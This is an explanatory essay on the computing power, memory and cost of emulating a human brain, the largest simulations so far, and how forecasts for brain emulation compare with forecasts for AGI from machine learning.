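Engineers measure computing speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second. A brain model usually advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so one second of brain activity takes 10,000 steps. To run in real time, or as fast as a living brain, the computer must deliver

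*neurons × steps per second × operations per step + synapses × updates per second × operations per update*

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The number of synapses is less certain. A mid-range estimate is 170 trillion, and published calculations use figures from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the type used in the fruit fly model, takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. At 40 operations per millisecond, or four per time step, the human brain's neurons need 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If each synapse needs two operations per step, one to make its signal fade and one to pass the signal on, the synapses need 3.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a thousand times as much as the neurons.

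Nearly all of that work is unnecessary. If the average neuron spikes once a second, a synapse has no new signal to pass on in 9,999 steps out of 10,000. An event-driven program therefore updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. It can calculate the fading in the neuron, as in the fly model, where all of a neuron's inputs add to one fading total. The whole model then needs only about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

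Zanichelli and colleagues also consider a more detailed model, which divides each neuron into five compartments with their own voltages and ion channels and has synapses that weaken briefly after heavy use. The survey's published data imply about 345 operations per step for each neuron and 8 for each synapse. In an event-driven version, each arriving spike requires about 100 operations, because the program has to calculate how far the synapse has recovered since the last spike. That is still far fewer than the 80,000 operations required for 10,000 updates of 8 operations each.

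| Real-time human model | Neurons (FLOP/s) | Synapses (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons, every synapse updated at every step | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Point neurons, event-driven synapses | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Five compartments, every synapse updated at every step | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Five compartments, event-driven synapses | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ |

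Event-driven programs save less computation when neurons spike often, because tracking the spikes also takes computation. All four versions leave out long-term plasticity, so none could form lasting memories.

### The 2008 range

Sandberg and Bostrom made similar calculations for most of their levels of detail. A terabyte (TB) is 10¹² bytes.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | 10¹⁵ | 50 TB |
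| Spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 TB |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 10,000 TB |
| Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ TB |
| Distribution of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ TB |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ TB |

Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a spiking network appears to contain a mistake. They assume 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations and 1,000 steps a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹. Zanichelli and colleagues quote the roadmap's range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, which leaves out the single-molecule level.

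The five-compartment model belongs at the electrophysiology level but needs only about a seven-hundredth of the roadmap's 10²² FLOP/s. The newer figures are lower mainly because they are based on dividing each neuron into fewer compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for 10¹⁵ compartments in the whole brain, or about 10,000 per neuron, whereas five per neuron gives a total of 430 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues think a handful per neuron may be enough in many situations, but they warn that a faithful model might need hundreds. No experiment has yet shown that the simpler neuron model is good enough.

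By these newer estimates, a single modern graphics processor (GPU) could run a worm or fly brain, and a small cluster could run a mouse brain. For a human brain, Zanichelli and colleagues suggest a cluster like Colossus, which the AI company xAI built from 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They put the cluster's theoretical peak at over 10²⁰ FLOP/s. However, an H100 reaches its peak only when it multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers, as language models do. A brain model mostly does small, scattered calculations, which the chip runs at about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at standard precision. At that speed, the five-compartment model would need about 209,000 chips if it updated every synapse at every step.

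### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

A chip can do arithmetic only on numbers that have reached it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, after twenty years processing is about 59,000 times as fast, memory reading 110 times and connections 29 times.

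This gap is a serious problem for brain models because they do so little computation on each number they read. If each synapse in the five-compartment model takes up 16 bytes, all 170 trillion need 2.7 petabytes (2.7 × 10¹⁵ bytes). Reading them 10,000 times a second means moving 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes in its fast memory and reads about three terabytes a second.

| H100 chips needed for | Every synapse at every step | Event-driven synapses |
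|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | 4,700 |
| Reading memory | 9 million | at least 3,600 |
| Holding the synapses | 34,000 | 34,000 |

Event-driven updates remove most of the memory reads and arithmetic, but the computer must still store every synapse, including inactive ones. The number of chips needed therefore depends mainly on how much memory each chip has.

The chips also have to send one another messages about which neurons have spiked. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, identify this communication as the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons. The messages are tiny and go to many destinations. In a simulation that Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe in *CerebroSim*, the average message was 357 bytes, while network links usually need messages of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to work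 at full speed. Their program bundles messages going the same way. It also uses the time that real signals take to travel along nerve fibres, which gives the average message about 76 simulation steps to arrive.

These delays limit how much faster than a living brain an emulation could run. The computer has 100 microseconds for each step at real-time speed, and 10 at ten times real time. If 20,000 H100s shared the five-compartment model, each would have 4.3 million neurons. Updating them would take about 11 microseconds even at reduced precision, so five times real time might be possible but ten times would not. Using more chips would shorten the calculation but raise the cost. At 100 times real time, each step would last one microsecond, about the time a message takes to make one hop on the network Feng and colleagues used. Signals on long nerve fibres have more time than this, but some signals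 have to arrive by the next step.

Small networks avoid much of this problem. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a system that runs a model of a small patch of cortex 20 times faster than real time. Golosio and colleagues' larger model, which covers 32 visual areas of a macaque monkey's brain, has 4.1 million neurons on 32 GPUs and runs about 15 times slower than real time.

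### The largest runs

The table shows the biggest recent simulations, along with the network that Golosio and colleagues used to test their software.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 48 trillion | 14,012 GPUs |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | nearly 10 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes |
| Golosio and colleagues, 2025 | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | 1,024 GPUs |
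| CerebroSim on LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes |

A node is one of the many linked computers that make up a supercomputer.

The Fudan model ran at 1/120 of real time and covered about five minutes of brain activity, according to Asimov Press, so the run would have taken about ten hours. This was much faster than an earlier simulation on Japan's K computer, which took over 40 minutes to cover one second with only 1.86 billion neurons, according to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). But the Fudan researchers inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, and they gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has.

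The mouse model is much smaller, but its neurons have branches and detailed electrical properties. The Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. SciTechDaily reports that it covers 86 connected regions and draws on the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections. It includes only the cortex, and most of the mouse's 70 million neurons are elsewhere in the brain. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse, so the model's wiring can't be a copy of one mouse's.

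Researchers at Jülich in Germany, some of whom worked with Golosio, are preparing a larger simulation on the supercomputer JUPITER. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reports that they had demonstrated a network on JUPITER with the human cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. In the 2025 paper, however, the 20 billion neurons are a projection from tests on fewer GPUs. Golosio and colleagues ran their random test network on up to 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. To estimate how much memory bigger networks would need, they had four GPUs each build one share of a network as though thousands of others were building the rest, without simulating any activity.

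CerebroSim, which Feng and colleagues ran on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen, has the most synapses of the four. It sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of its nodes' theoretical peak, which shows how little of the work is arithmetic. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they thought there was too little evidence to set its rules for a whole brain.

### Brain-sized models and particular brains

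CerebroSim's network is the size of a brain, but its way of saving memory leaves it far from a copy of one. Feng and colleagues divided an MRI scan into about 20,000 small blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter. The scan also set how likely neurons in one block were to connect to those in another, but the program chose the individual connections at random.

CerebroSim can regenerate a neuron's synapses each time the neuron spikes instead of storing them. This works because the synapses are generated from "random" numbers that a computer produces by a fixed procedure, so the same starting number always gives the same synapses. In tests on a small part of the model, regenerating synapses and using a more compact index together reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original.

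The method works only because the wiring contains so little information. A real connectome results from growth and experience, and no known short recipe would regenerate it, so a computer would have to store it, along with any synapses that changed with learning. The details that the method chooses at random also affect what a model can do, as the shuffled fly model showed when it lost the feeding response.

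Tangermann quotes Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, who told New Scientist that even with simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain". That fairly describes the human-scale runs. They are good evidence that computers can handle the number of parts, but almost no evidence that the result would think. They may still be useful for studying activity that depends on broad patterns of connection, such as the spread of an epileptic seizure.

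### Matching the brain's work without copying it

All these estimates are for copying the brain's mechanism. A machine that only has to do the brain's useful work may need much less computing power. A pocket calculator adds two numbers with a few hundred operations at most, but simulating the voltages in its circuits during that addition would take millions.

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined the smaller requirement in "How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?" (2020). He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He concluded that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹.

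One of his methods starts with the brain's parts. He took 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, an average of 0.1 to 1 spike a second, and 1 to 100 operations for each spike that reaches a synapse:

*10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s*

*10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s*

Another method compares part of the brain with a program that does a similar job, then scales up. Moravec had already done this with the retina, and Sandberg and Bostrom list his result as 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Carlsmith also considered the brain's energy use, which is 20 watts. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so at body temperature the brain could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. This limit covers only one kind of operation, and the brain probably performs far fewer.

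Carlsmith's central figure is about 14,000 times lower than the five-compartment estimate with constant updates. Counting synapses only when spikes arrive accounts for a factor of about 40, and the rest comes from assuming that software can replace detailed biology with something simpler. His figure is close to the event-driven estimate for point neurons because the arithmetic is much the same.

A single H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so on this estimate one chip might be fast enough to match a person. But the model must also fit in memory. Even at one byte per synapse, the brain's 170 trillion synapses would fill the memory of more than 2,000 H100s, unless the software stored the same knowledge more compactly. Carlsmith also assumed that the right software exists, and finding it may be the hardest part. His estimate helps in judging whether computers are fast enough for AGI,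 but it should not be read as the computing power an emulation would need.

### What an emulation would cost to run

The author of the rough 2026 estimate of scanning time also calculated a running cost, again partly with an AI model. The starting point is the five-compartment model. Adding the data needed for long-term plasticity doubles the memory to about 5 petabytes, and storing some numbers less precisely reduces it to about 3.5. The author then assumes that the program could drop many weak synapses without harm, which would let the model fit into about 20,000 H100-class chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the cost is

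*20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour*

That comes to about $350 million a year for one emulated person. Nobody has tested whether a brain model would still work after losing so many synapses. If those synapses were kept, the author estimates that the model would need about 40,000 chips and cost about $80,000 an hour.

A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation would be 200 times as expensive. If it ran at five times real time for the same hourly price, each hour of its thinking would cost $8,000, or 40 times the professional's rate.

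The cost gap between an emulation and other AI is wider. A language model writes a 2,000-word memo in about 3,000 tokens, which cost 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. An emulation that spent three hours on the memo would cost $120,000. This comparison favours the language model, which may reason at length before answering or write a worse memo. But even if it used a thousand times as many tokens, the memo would cost at most $90. The emulation's 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading model, at 8 to 16 chips each, or 200 copies of a future model that needed 100 chips.

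The author concludes that emulations would be uncompetitive for almost all cognitive work. The exact prices are uncertain, but the gap is wide enough that the conclusion would hold even if they were far off.

### Ways to cut the cost

Using point neurons would save less than the operation counts suggest, because memory needs determine the number of chips. The model must still store each synapse's strength, delay and target neuron. If these fitted into four bytes per synapse, they would take up 0.68 petabytes and need 8,500 chips, which would cost $17,000 an hour.

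Cheaper memory would help more. Event-driven models leave most synapses untouched at any moment, so they may not need to keep everything in an AI chip's fast, expensive memory. Neuromorphic chips go further and place memory beside many small processors that act only when spikes arrive. Zanichelli and colleagues mention Hala Point, an Intel system at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States that can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 such systems to hold a human brain's neurons, but more than 1,300 to hold its synapses.

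In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom found that the amount of memory a dollar buys grew tenfold every 4.8 years. At that rate, costs would fall 200-fold in about 11 years, but memory prices have since fallen more slowly. Cheaper general-purpose hardware would also make other AI cheaper, so it could bring the cost of emulations down to human wages without making them competitive with other machines. Neuromorphic chips are a better answer to the cost problem because they might favour brain models in particular, but nobody has run a human-scale emulation on them.

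Distillation would replace the emulation with a smaller network trained to reproduce what it does. If that network needed anywhere near Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running it might cost no more than running an ordinary language model, but the training data would be expensive. An hour of emulation costs $40,000 and, at the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimated for human behaviour, yields 4.5 kilobytes of data. Recording the activity inside the emulation would yield far more data, and developers might be able to replace the emulation one region at a time.

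A distilled network would be a simulation, so it could fail in situations outside its training data. It would probably copy what a person does over the next few seconds more reliably than how they learn and change over several years, because examples of long-term change require very long runs. Distillation could therefore make emulations competitive for short tasks, where language models would compete most strongly, but it might lose the continual learning that other AI lacks.

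An emulation with working plasticity would have an advantage over AI if no other machine could learn a job over several months. But an employer could still hire a person for a small fraction of the price, so the first emulations would make economic sense mainly for work that a living person cannot do, such as experiments that restart the same brain from the same moment hundreds of times.

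## When each route might arrive

Published forecasts for a human brain emulation range from the late 2040s to 2125. Central estimates for AGI built by machine learning range from 2028 to 2116. Forecasters disagree about the pace of progress, define success differently, and make different assumptions about what has to happen first.

### Forecasts for emulation

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) estimated a 50% chance of human brain emulation before 2064, assuming it arrives at all. Later authors sometimes credit this widely quoted date to the 2008 roadmap, which Sandberg co-wrote.

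Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists from August to October 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025). Schons gave a timetable in his 2026 article for Asimov Press, and the Allen Institute published a similar assessment in May 2026. Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, aims to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

| Forecast | Method | What counts as success | Central date | Conditions |
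|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | Computer model with random inputs | A one-to-one model of how a whole human brain functions | Human 2064 | Emulation is possible and computers become powerful enough |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024 survey | Median of neuroscientists' answers | Reproduces the brain's internal causes so closely that nobody could tell its behaviour from the original's | Worm 2045, mouse 2065, human 2125 | None |
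| Schons in Asimov Press, 2026 | Technology trends, costs and expert interviews | An accurate model of a typical brain, without any individual's memories | Fly or fish 2029–2034, mouse 2030s, human late 2040s | Heavy funding, and success with small animals first |
| Allen Institute, 2026 | Summary of the survey of the field that Schons led | Behaves as a brain does, for the same reasons | Fly or fish 2029–2034, human in a few decades | Unprecedented funding for a human brain |
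| Eon Systems, 2026 | Company target | A mouse brain emulation | Mouse about 2028 | A goal rather than a forecast |

The Allen Institute's dates are not a second, independent estimate, because its researcher Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the survey of the field that Schons led, and both articles draw on that survey.

The neuroscientists also gave the years by which they were 10% and 90% confident, and the medians for a human brain were 2075 and 2200. They chose from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and 2150, so rounding could have moved the human median by up to 15 years. Response rates were low, at 12.1% among memory specialists and 7.3% among the other neuroscientists. However, the invitation did not mention emulation, so enthusiasts had no special reason to reply. The survey closed before Google released PATHFINDER, one of the advances that persuaded Schons to take emulation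 seriously.

Schons calls his dates optimistic. He says the mouse brain could easily take ten years longer and the human brain 20 to 50 years longer, at ten times the cost. Even with 50 years added, a human emulation would arrive in the late 2090s, before the neuroscientists' median.

His date for emulating a mouse in the 2030s depends on inferring what most neurons do from their structure and molecules, which nobody has yet managed and which Schons himself calls speculative. Researchers would need to do this because they can't yet record the whole brain directly. Recording every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second, about 700 times as many as the best current methods provide. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, wrote that robust recording of a whole mouse brain may not arrive until late this century, if at all. *The Prospects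 of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) had already listed tiny probes for recording inside a living brain as one of the two most uncertain factors.

Eon's target of emulating a mouse by 2028 is much harder to believe. A programme at the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring map by 2033. Eon would have to map the brain far faster than that or guess most of the wiring.

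### How Sandberg's model works

Sandberg assumed that emulation needs enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, a scanner with the necessary resolution, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Since nobody knows when these will be available, he had a computer choose plausible values at random, calculate the resulting date, and repeat the process 100,000 times. Each run, or scenario, had five steps:

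1. Choose how much detail the emulation needs, most often something near the roadmap's electrophysiology level. This determines the required computing power, *C*.
2. Choose a budget for computers, *B*, between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. Choose a curve for how much computing power a dollar will buy in each year, *M(t)*, by fitting it to a random sample of historical data.
4. Choose a year within three decades of 2014 when serious work on scanning begins.
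5. Choose how long scanning and neuroscience take after that. Scanning takes about ten years on average, while the time for neuroscience varies much more widely.

The hardware is ready in the first year when the project can afford it, and the emulation arrives when the slowest requirement is met:

*T_hardware = first year t in which M(t) × B ≥ C*

*T_emulation = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)*

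Emulation has to wait for the slowest of its three requirements. If hardware is ready in 2055, scanning in 2037 and neuroscience in 2060, for example, emulation arrives in 2060. If the three were independent and each had a 50% chance of being ready by some year, the chance that all three were ready by then would be only 12.5%. In Sandberg's model they are partly linked, because scanning and neuroscience start in the same year.

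Of the scenarios that produced an emulation, only 2.4% did so before 2040, a quarter before 2053, and three-quarters before 2080. In 20% of all scenarios, computers never became powerful enough. If these count as failures, the chance of emulation by 2064 falls from 50% to 40%. The 40% figure still leaves out the possibility that brains are not computable or that scans can't capture what matters, because Sandberg saw no way to estimate how likely that was.

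The result is very sensitive to the curve for computing power.

| Assumption about computing power per dollar | Median date, if emulation arrives | Scenarios in which hardware is never good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Growth levels off, newer data | 2064 | 20% |
| Growth levels off, older data | 2059 | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | None |

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, had objected to an earlier version of the model because it assumed that the cost of computing would soon stop falling. The steady curve removes that limit, but it follows the slow long-run trend rather than the faster growth after 2000, so the median date for emulation moved 51 years later. Sandberg warned that his model mostly combines his own guesses.

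Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Newer estimates suggest that neuroscience may be the last. If 20,000 H100 chips are enough for an emulation, they would cost $500–600 million at $25,000–30,000 each, which is within Sandberg's largest budget. Sandberg also expected storage to be sufficient long before processing speed, but memory now determines how many chips are needed.

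The order affects how much warning people would get. If hardware comes last, working emulations of small animals should appear years before a human one. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent stagnation, and there might already be enough computers to run many copies of a human emulation at once.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

One earlier forecast has failed. In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that a detailed model of a human brain could be built within ten years. He led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, Switzerland, which began in 2005 as a collaboration with IBM to build a digital rodent brain.

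In 2015 his team published a model of about 31,000 neurons in a tiny piece of rat cortex. Schons reports that the project's partial rat brain models later reached 4.2 million neurons. That is about 2% of a rat's neurons, and roughly one for every 20,000 in a human brain. The team had to infer most of the wiring because no synapse-level map of a rat brain existed. The project ended in 2024 without emulating a whole rodent brain.

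The European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals when it started in 2013, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management, and the project later moved away from building a single simulated brain. By the time it ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million and produced brain atlases, software and a shared research platform called EBRAINS. Much of the money went to work other than simulation, so the project is a poor test of what the same sum could achieve if spent entirely on emulation.

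A dispute from the same period shows why a forecast needs an agreed test. In 2009 a rival group at IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, and Markram publicly accused the group's leader, Dharmendra Modha, of fakery. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* points out that the accusation also cast doubt on Markram's own work, because anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain.

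Markram's failure is a good reason to discount dates from people raising money for the work, including Eon's target and, to a lesser extent, Schons's timetable. Schons's is easier to check because it starts with a fly or fish by 2034. If that fails, his later dates will lose most of their support before the 2040s.

### Forecasts for AGI by machine learning

Forecasts for AGI have moved much earlier in the past few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports this shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. The central estimates from the markets and models are now in the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years.

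The table compares three sources. Metaculus is a website where members of the public make forecasts, and its dates are from July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines". Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023.

| Source | What must happen | Central date |
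|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a typed Turing test, does well in two written tests and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, answers exam questions, writes programs and has a robot assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
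| Forecasting Research Institute | AI does better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Combined with the experts' median date of 2050, which assumes that this happens, that implies a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. The median date among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, was 2047. The institute thinks the experts may be too cautious, since AI has recently reached test results sooner than the typical expert expected.

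The wording of a question can affect forecasts as much as the forecasters' beliefs do. Grace and colleagues' two questions are nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks, but the answers are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time needed to put machines to work, but both questions were about when machines would be able to do the work, whether or not anybody used them. The researchers surveyed probably pictured something different when they read "occupation". Answers this inconsistent are weak evidence for any exact date, though the estimates for both questions moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations.

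The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, relies heavily on METR's time horizons. In the group's "Q1 2026 Timelines Update", Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, it would take about 3.4 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours and about 7 to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. If the trend continued, models would pass these marks around the middle of 2027 and in the second half of 2028. But the horizons mostly measure software tasks, at lengths where the model fails half the time, and the 16-hour starting point is itself uncertain. A one-year horizon would therefore be strong evidence of progress but would not be enough to meet the stricter definitions of AGI in the table.

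Every central date in the table is earlier than the neuroscientists' 2125, and all but one are earlier than Sandberg's 2064. Only Schons's date for human brain emulation, in the late 2040s, overlaps with the later AGI forecasts. That estimate is optimistic and depends on heavy funding, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is for an unusually demanding form of AGI. Comparing the two dates alone therefore understates the case for machine learning.

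### Biological anchors

Researchers can also use the brain to forecast AGI without copying it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used it to estimate how much computation developers might need to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method is known as biological anchors.

She started with Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would probably be enough to match the brain's work, and assumed that a machine might need about ten times as much. She then estimated the computation needed for training:

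*training computation = FLOP/s × seconds per training example × number of examples*

The computation needed depends heavily on the length of an example. A model that gets feedback after one second needs far less than one that has to wait a year, or over 30 million seconds. Cotra therefore considered several possible lengths and gave each a weight. She also used two simpler comparisons. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ operations. Repeating the work of evolution, estimated from the activity of all nervous systems since they first appeared, would take about 10⁴¹ operations.

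Finally, she estimated when somebody could afford that much computation, given falling chip prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. Her estimate gave roughly even odds by 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median estimate earlier, to 2040.

The method requires no scan or model of a synapse, so it avoids the hardest problems of emulation. But it assumes that the brain's computation is a useful guide to what a very different machine needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches the dangers of AI, disputed this assumption in 2021, arguing that brains and computers use computation too differently.

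GPT-4 gives his objection some support. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, 20 times the total for a human lifetime. It still scored only 27% on the list of ten abilities. The lifetime total was therefore too low an estimate for the methods of 2023, perhaps because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. The evolutionary total is so large that it rules out very little. Biological anchors help check whether a date is plausible, but they cannot show which method will work.

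### Emulation as a backstop

Emulation might limit how long AGI takes to arrive, because even if machine learning and other methods failed, better microscopes and computers could eventually make it possible to copy a working brain. Nick Bostrom made a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that having several routes makes it more likely that one will succeed, and that emulation depends less than the others on new theoretical insight.

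This argument gives a much later date than its supporters might hope. The median neuroscientist was 90% confident of a human emulation only by 2200, and about one in ten respondents thought there was less than a 10% chance that anyone would ever make one. Sandberg's 2064 doesn't work as a latest date either, because it gives only a 50% chance of emulation by then, even assuming that emulation eventually succeeds.

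A war, a long recession or a ban on powerful computers would hold back both machine learning and brain emulation. Emulation also depends on machine learning to trace and proofread neurons, and on the chips that AI companies pay to develop. It would therefore work as a backstop only if machine learning ran into a scientific limit while tools for neuroscience kept improving.

In that case, emulation could gain money and talent from AI. Emulation research receives roughly the low tens of millions of dollars a year, according to a 2026 estimate, so even one large AI company could multiply its funding many times over. More money would immediately pay for microscopes and staff, but how much it would improve knowledge of plasticity is much harder to predict. The backstop argument is therefore good evidence that AGI will arrive eventually, but weak evidence that it will arrive this century.

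### Whether partial knowledge would produce AI first

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects brain-like AGI to arrive before brain emulation. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, he argues that researchers working towards emulation would first understand the brain's learning algorithms well enough to build such an AGI, and that somebody would then do so.

Randal Koene, a co-founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, has moved towards a similar view. He told the *Brain Inspired* podcast that he used to stress how little people would have to understand about the brain to emulate it. He now thinks that was somewhat naive, because builders need to test their models. To tell whether a model of a hippocampus works properly, for example, they must know a good deal about how a hippocampus works.

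Some opponents of emulation research add that long before anyone could emulate a whole brain, researchers would probably have accurate models of single neurons, small circuits or particular forms of learning, and AI companies could borrow them. Researchers might also use machine learning to fill gaps in an emulation. If they trained the added parts to make the whole system perform well, it could become more capable without becoming more like a human brain.

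People who expect little spillover reply that you can copy something without understanding it, just as anyone can run a program that factorises large numbers without knowing how it works. The person who made the 2026 estimate also calculated that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience now contributes little to progress in AI and emulation is a small part of neuroscience.

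Both sides have some historical support. Studies of the cat's visual cortex inspired the design of networks that later learned to recognise images. But nobody has pointed to an improvement in leading AI models that came from the complete fly connectome published in 2024.

How soon brain research helps AI developers depends on what kind of knowledge it produces. A wiring map alone would probably be of little use to them, but a rule for how synapses change with experience could help straight away. If neuroscientists found a rule that let the brain learn new things without overwriting old ones, developers could try it in an ordinary artificial neural network within weeks. An emulation that used the same rule would still need a scan of a whole brain.

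The claim that brain-inspired AI would come before a full emulation is therefore convincing, but this does not mean that emulation research is bringing AGI much closer now. The estimate of one day is for a small increase in spending at an early stage. A well-funded project close to solving plasticity could have a far larger effect.

### How much AI could speed up emulation

If AGI arrives first, it could help build emulations. Software has already taken over much of the proofreading, and a more capable AI could design experiments, write brain models and find errors in scans. Schons doubts that these gains would multiply across the whole process, because its dozens of steps depend on one another. Much of the work involves handling tissue, which takes practice, and chemical reactions can't be hurried.

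The author of the 2026 estimate tried to work out the shortest possible time from AGI to a human emulation, assuming that AI could do all the thinking almost instantly. The remaining steps are mostly physical:

- **Learning the rules for neurons.** Researchers would grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine how they had changed. The cells take one to three months to mature. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough.
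- **Testing on animals.** Researchers would first need to scan and emulate at least one mouse, and perhaps a monkey.
- **Scanning a human brain.** Preparing the tissue would take several weeks however much money was available. Finishing the scan in three months instead of a year would require four times as many microscopes and workers.

Most of these steps have to happen in order. The author thinks six months is possible if there is about $10 billion for equipment and everything works first time, but that more than a year is more realistic. This estimate is a rough minimum rather than a forecast, and studying long-term learning could lengthen it. Researchers have to wait six months to find out what a mouse remembers after six months, even if the emulation runs five times faster than the animal.

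If emulation followed soon after AGI, most emulation forecasts would be far too late. If Metaculus's October 2032 date for AGI were right and emulation took only a year longer, it would arrive in late 2033, three decades before Sandberg's median. Sandberg did not include help from AGI in his model, so his date is more useful as an estimate of when emulation would arrive if AGI does not come first.

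People would also need a reason to build an emulation once they had AGI. At an estimated $40,000 an hour, it would be a poor way to do ordinary work. They might still want one for medical research or to preserve a person's mind. In either case, emulation would arrive sooner because of AGI and would no longer be a route to it.

### What should change a forecast

The table lists results that should change a reasonable forecast. In the middle column, "via AGI" means emulation would come earlier mainly because AI could help build it.

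| Observation | Human emulation | AGI by machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| An emulated worm, fly or fish learns and forgets as the living animal does | Earlier | Little change |
| Researchers can predict what a neuron does from its structure and molecules | Much earlier | Little change |
| An accurate model turns out to need hundreds of molecular labels | Later | No change |
| A learning rule from the brain lets AI keep learning after training | Earlier, via AGI | Much earlier |
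| AI completes projects lasting several weeks without supervision | Earlier, via AGI | Earlier |
| Time horizons stop growing for several years | Later | Later |
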